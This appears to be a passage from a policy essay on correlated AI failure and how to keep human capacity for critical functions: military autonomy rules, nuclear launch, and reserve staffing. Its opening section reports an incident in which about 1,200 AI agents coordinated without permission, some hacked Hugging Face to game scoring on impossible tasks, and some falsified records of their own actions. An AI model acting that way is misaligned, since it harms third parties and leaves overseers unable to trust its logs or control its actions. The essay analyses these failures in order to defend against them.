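A correlated defection also requires AI systems to coordinate, and in July 2026 a large group of them did so without permission. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. By 13 July, five days after the first message, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

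Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

How the agents were organised is the most relevant finding here. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents that investigators sampled at random had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

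According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the models and held the agents' records. A hospital that buys an agent from a vendor would normally see less of what the agent does.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, though the falsifications the investigators found were easy to notice. An inspector who relies on logs should want some that the AI system cannot write to.

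This is strong evidence that copies of a model can find one another, divide up work and make individual sacrifices for a shared aim, without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the defection story. The agents wanted to pass a test, and nothing in the account suggests they were after lasting power. They began to cooperate within hours, so the incident doesn't show that AI systems would behave well for years while waiting for a better opportunity. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

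The setting was also unusual. The agents had been given hacking tasks, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that a second OpenAI model accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. Models from rival companies might cooperate less readily. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board, though many may not have found it.

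The investigation was also limited. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the company's safeguards and events after 13 July, and the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot", which is easier to support than their view that it might be the last.

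### Human judgment in the use of force

A joint failure would be most dangerous in the armed forces, which the EU AI Act does not cover. The main American rule is a Department of Defense policy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive does not set an approval rule. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that US policy does not prohibit weapons that find and attack targets without manual control. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official maintains that a human is always in the loop. That may be true of current practice, but the directive does not require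 it.

The directive therefore sets no limit on volume, and a commander may release one drone or a thousand with a single decision. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which could leave out much of the software that supplies a commander with targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that selects targets as a weapon system. The gap is becoming more important. A targeting doctrine approved in April opens the way to more use of AI in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

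The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. It can also waive most of its review process "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Congress has mainly asked for information. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records a newer provision on notice of waivers.

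In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered that the directive be updated by early September and reviewed every year after that. The update does not seem to have been published by early December. Annual reviews could keep the rule in line with the technology, but each one also gives officials a chance to loosen it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of this into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft of the annual defence bill that the committee finished in June. The draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, which could reveal a fault that many systems share. But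 the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress had not passed a final bill by early December.

Manual control is an effective fail-safe only if enough people are available to exercise it. If one operator supervises 100 drones and can fly only one by hand, manual control saves 1 percent of them. The Pentagon is planning for larger numbers of drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. If the command standardises software as well as purchasing, more of the force could fail from the same cause.

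### Nuclear launch decisions

American law on nuclear launch is less strict than many people would expect. In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This declaration lacks the detail and penalties of a prohibition. The Senate committee's draft would go further and ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

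Under existing US military procedure, only the president can order a nuclear launch, and at least two officers must act together to fire a land-based missile. Even if every AI system defected, the systems could not easily replace those officers, so this is one of the few functions where a requirement for human involvement would probably still hold.

AI could still influence the decision through the information that reaches the president. If missiles appeared to be on their way, the president might have only minutes to respond. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile, because one fault is unlikely to affect both. If the same AI model interpreted both sets of data, a single error could produce two matching false warnings. The committee's draft would not prevent this, nor would it ban AI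 from choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would impose that ban, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Slow adoption or competitive pressure

How close delegation comes to a dangerous level will depend on how fast organisations hand over critical work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the handover to be slow because mistakes in safety-critical work have serious consequences, regulators want evidence, and good test results often fail to carry over into practice. They cite a widely used sepsis prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers studied it in a hospital. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and controlling AI.

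In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of processes that AI does faster and more cheaply. A company that keeps staff in such a process will lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their possible remedies, but they doubt that such rules would last under this pressure.

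The record so far supports each view in different sectors. Airline cockpits and locomotives seem to fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since accidents there are public and people have kept their posts for decades. Cigna's claim reviews and Britain's reform of automated decisions seem closer to Kulveit's, since each decision costs little and few outsiders notice when the human check disappears. The armed forces are the hardest case for a reassuring view, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

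Both accounts can also come true in the same workplace. A regulated company may keep every required post for twenty years while AI takes over the tasks those posts involved. Anyone counting posts would see slow adoption, while $a$ fell steadily because fewer staff could still do the job without AI. Regularly measuring how well staff manage without AI would show, before a failure occurs, which account is closer to the truth.

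### Rules aimed at the total

Lawmakers could regulate the gap between $a$ and $n$ directly. The simplest way is to require **manual reserve capacity**, which means keeping enough qualified people to run a function at a minimum level. The grid company would need eight more operators on each shift. Filling eight positions around the clock takes 40 to 48 people, which would cost $8 million to $9.6 million a year at $200,000 each. For a company with five million customers, that is less than $2 per customer a year.

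Reservists would be cheaper. Training 40 former operators for ten eight-hour days a year would cost about $320,000 at $100 an hour, but they could help only with functions where $w$ is long enough for them to arrive. The bank could not sensibly keep 360 spare employees, but it might need only a small fraction of that number to pay wages and pensions while it delayed loans.

Some institutions already maintain reserves of this kind. Sweden, where people rarely use cash, requires its largest banks to keep cash withdrawals available. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation.

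Drills are the only good way to find out what $a$ is. A drill at one organisation can miss shared dependencies, because its neighbours' systems keep working. In the example, the hospital group and its neighbour would have to practise losing the model on the same day for the group to learn that they both use it. Regulators would have to run most of these joint drills on simulators or in quiet periods, since switching off AI at several hospitals at once could harm patients.

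Financial regulation has begun to limit **reliance on one supplier**. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to assess the risk of depending too heavily on one technology supplier and to plan how they would leave it. European authorities directly supervise the suppliers they designate as critical. The act doesn't set a maximum share for any supplier.

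The White House memorandum also criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and calls for models from several, apparently because a single supplier could cut the military off. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum also calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. This protects troops mid-mission, but it also prevents a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw from withdrawing the model on its own authority.

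Using several suppliers can mean more errors in normal times, because some of the work goes to weaker models. Suppose the best model makes one serious error per 1,000 decisions and the second-best makes five. Over a million decisions, using only the best gives 1,000 errors, while splitting the work equally gives 3,000. The benefit of using several suppliers may also be smaller than it looks, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

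The most complete model for such a rule comes from the power grid. Planners and operators must ensure that the grid can survive the loss of any single element, such as its largest generator or a major line. They keep enough spare power to cover the largest single loss, and after a loss, they prepare for the next one.

Applied to AI, the rule would require each essential function to keep running after the loss of any one model. Suppose a region must issue at least 5,000 urgent drug orders a day. One model handles 7,000, a second handles 2,000, and clinicians working without AI handle 1,000. If the first model fails, the region can still issue 3,000 orders a day, so it needs reserve capacity for another 2,000. At five minutes an order, that is about 167 hours of work a day, or 28 clinicians who can each spare six hours.

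Such a rule would let delegation grow as long as the reserve grew with it. It would also give hospitals a reason to avoid depending on one dominant model, since the required reserve depends on the largest loss. A regulator would need to know which model each product uses, and vendors may regard that information as a trade secret.

The regulator would also have to decide correctly what counts as one element. Grid planners, for example, had not foreseen that one faulty line in Virginia could make a whole cluster of data centres disconnect. Two AI models could likewise turn out to be one element if they shared a flaw or cooperated in a defection. The reserve for essential functions should therefore include people who can do the work without any AI.
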